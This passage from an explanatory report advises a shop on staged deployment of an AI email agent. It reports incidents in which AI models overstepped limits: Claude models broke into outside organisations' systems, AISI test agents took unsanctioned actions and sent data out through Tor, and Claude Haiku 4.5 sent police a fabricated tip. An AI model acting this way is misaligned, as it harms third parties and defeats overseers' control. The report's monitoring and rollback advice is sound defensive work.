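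In a fourth case, involving much simpler work, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions and describes Anthropic's response. The gate in the table's second row comes from Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

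| Test | What the testers permitted | What happened | Time to detection | Gate added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Open internet access, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Up to three days, then about an hour to contain | Staff must justify internet access each time, and live monitoring can block actions |
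| Anthropic with Irregular, April to July 2026 | Attacks on a fictional machine, supposedly without internet access | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | About three months for the earliest case | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual roles |
| Anthropic's web tasks, July 2026 | Live web pages, but no logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | About two months, including the time to report it | No live internet access in internal evaluations until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring works |

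The two cybersecurity tests in the table are a poor guide to how often an office agent would misbehave. The models were told to break into something, and some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured so that the task seemed impossible by the intended route. Results also varied widely by model, with Claude Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

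The testers' mistakes are more relevant to the shop. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's rules for the web tasks listed forbidden actions but didn't mention submitting forms, and a submitted form reached the police. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and clicking links, would have ruled out submitting forms without anyone having to think of it.

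AISI also hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Adding it is sensible, but ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the software project.

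Slow detection is the most worrying of these problems. AISI's alarm went off because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Without that alarm, the agent might have continued for longer, since nobody was watching the test as it ran. Anthropic identified its three break-ins the day after it stopped its cybersecurity tests. The evidence had been in the records, in one case since April, but nobody had looked for it. A month without alarms is therefore weak evidence that an agent is behaving well, unless somebody has been reading the records of what it did.

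### Widening access on evidence

Under staged access, an agent does real work, starting with tasks where a mistake would do little harm. The company increases the agent's access and independence in steps, and evaluates it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce them. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners call this progressive deployment. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Directorate repeated its advice that organisations should increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

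Staged access produces the best evidence of the three choices, because the agent deals with real customers while staff can still catch its mistakes. It also takes the most work, because somebody has to define the stages, measure the results and be willing to withdraw access from a tool that colleagues have come to depend on.

The Five Eyes guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners also has a stricter rule, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep version B away from customer records however well it performed. The agencies don't explain how an agent could be approved for sensitive work. A cautious reading is that companies can widen access within low-risk work now, but should wait for better standards and testing methods before going beyond it. The advice isn't binding on the shop, but a director who goes further should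 do so knowingly and sign for the decision.

The agencies also recommend considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Refunds don't need one, because version A already pays every refund that the warehouse's records support. If a customer describes an order without giving its number, version B can find the number and pass it to the part of version A that makes payments, which still checks the return and the customer's address. Staff can handle goodwill payments. Version B then needs no refund tool, which removes the largest risk in the original proposal with almost no drawback.

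### Four stages for version B

| Stage | What version B does | What staff do | Worst likely result if an email steers the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated trial | Answers invented customers | Check every answer | Nothing real, if the isolation holds |
| 2. General questions | Drafts replies about delivery times and return rules, without customer records | Approve every reply | A tired employee sends a misleading answer |
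| 3. Customers' own orders | Drafts replies using only the record of the customer who wrote | Approve every reply | An employee approves a promise that the shop doesn't want to keep |
| 4. Independent replies | Sends replies itself, only to the address on the order | Read 30 of the 300 replies each day | Up to 300 customers a day receive wrong answers or false promises |

A company that follows the Five Eyes rule strictly would stop at the second stage. For each later stage, the operations director should read the last column first. If she couldn't accept the result listed there, she shouldn't proceed, even if the test scores are good.

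Version B can leave the isolated trial only if staff cannot make it do anything it isn't allowed to do. They try to make it write to an outside address, open a second customer's record and continue after a refusal. The administrator must also be able to stop it from a different machine within five minutes, which Yue could not do.

Before version B gets access to customer records, the shop should check that its approvers are paying attention. During the second stage, the reviewer mixes in ten bad drafts, such as a reply that promises free delivery for life. If staff catch fewer than eight, the shop should fix the approval process before it adds any sensitive data.

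Letting the agent reply on its own needs the most evidence, since nobody will read most of the emails before they go out. Suppose the shop first requires 3,000 drafts in a row without a serious error, meaning a false promise or another customer's data. At 300 drafts a day, this takes ten days. The shop could then be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.1 percent, or one every three or four days. If staff notice only 80 percent of bad drafts, that upper limit rises to 0.125 percent.

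The test is demanding. Even if version B made a serious error in only one email out of 5,000, it would have just a 55 percent chance of getting through 3,000 emails without one. Staying longer at the third stage is fairly cheap, though. Approving every draft takes ten hours a day and reading a sample of 30 takes one, so ten extra days add 90 hours of work, or 1,800 euros at 20 euros an hour.

This estimate comes from ordinary emails, so it doesn't cover attackers. The shop also can't rely on the model provider's tests alone, because Anthropic, in its follow-up on the cybersecurity incidents, describes how hard it is to build evaluations that predict real-world behaviour.

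### When to move back a stage

Moving an agent back to an earlier stage should be quick and need no proof of what went wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. At the shop, a setting in the mail system could turn version B's outgoing messages back into drafts, and version B must not be able to change that setting.

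| What staff notice | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| A serious error in a reply | Return to drafts until another 3,000 pass without one |
| A gap in the logs | Return to drafts until someone explains it |
| The provider replaces the model | Return to drafts and repeat the tests from the isolated trial |
| The team wants to add a tool | Test the new tool in isolation while the old version keeps working |
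| Version B tries something forbidden, even if a control blocks it | Return to the isolated trial |
| Signs of a break-in | Isolate the machine and revoke the tokens |

AISI's experience suggests that a more capable model can make an old decision unsafe. The support team may still object most to the third row, since a newer model is usually better. The shop should ask the provider for a fixed model version so that the team can choose when the model changes.

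Reading 30 replies a day won't catch every bad one. If 1 percent of replies, or three a day, are bad, staff have about a 27 percent chance of reading at least one on a given day and an 89 percent chance within a week. In that week, version B could have sent about 20 bad replies. The director has to decide whether the shop can apologise to 20 customers. If it can't, version B should stay at the third stage, where it still saves 15 hours a day.

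A company can tell that it has chosen staged access badly if an agent moves up a stage every month regardless of results, and staff can't remember it ever moving back. The stages then only delay approval. Agents can also be held at a stage too long. A team that has approved thousands of drafts without finding a serious error, and still can't get a decision on the next stage, will eventually start approving drafts without reading them.

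The reviewer recommends a 30-day isolated trial of version B without a refund tool. If it passes, he recommends letting it handle general questions. He also recommends keeping OpenClaw off work laptops and reviewing that ban after six months. The director signs both decisions and asks to see the results of the negative tests before version B reads its first real email.
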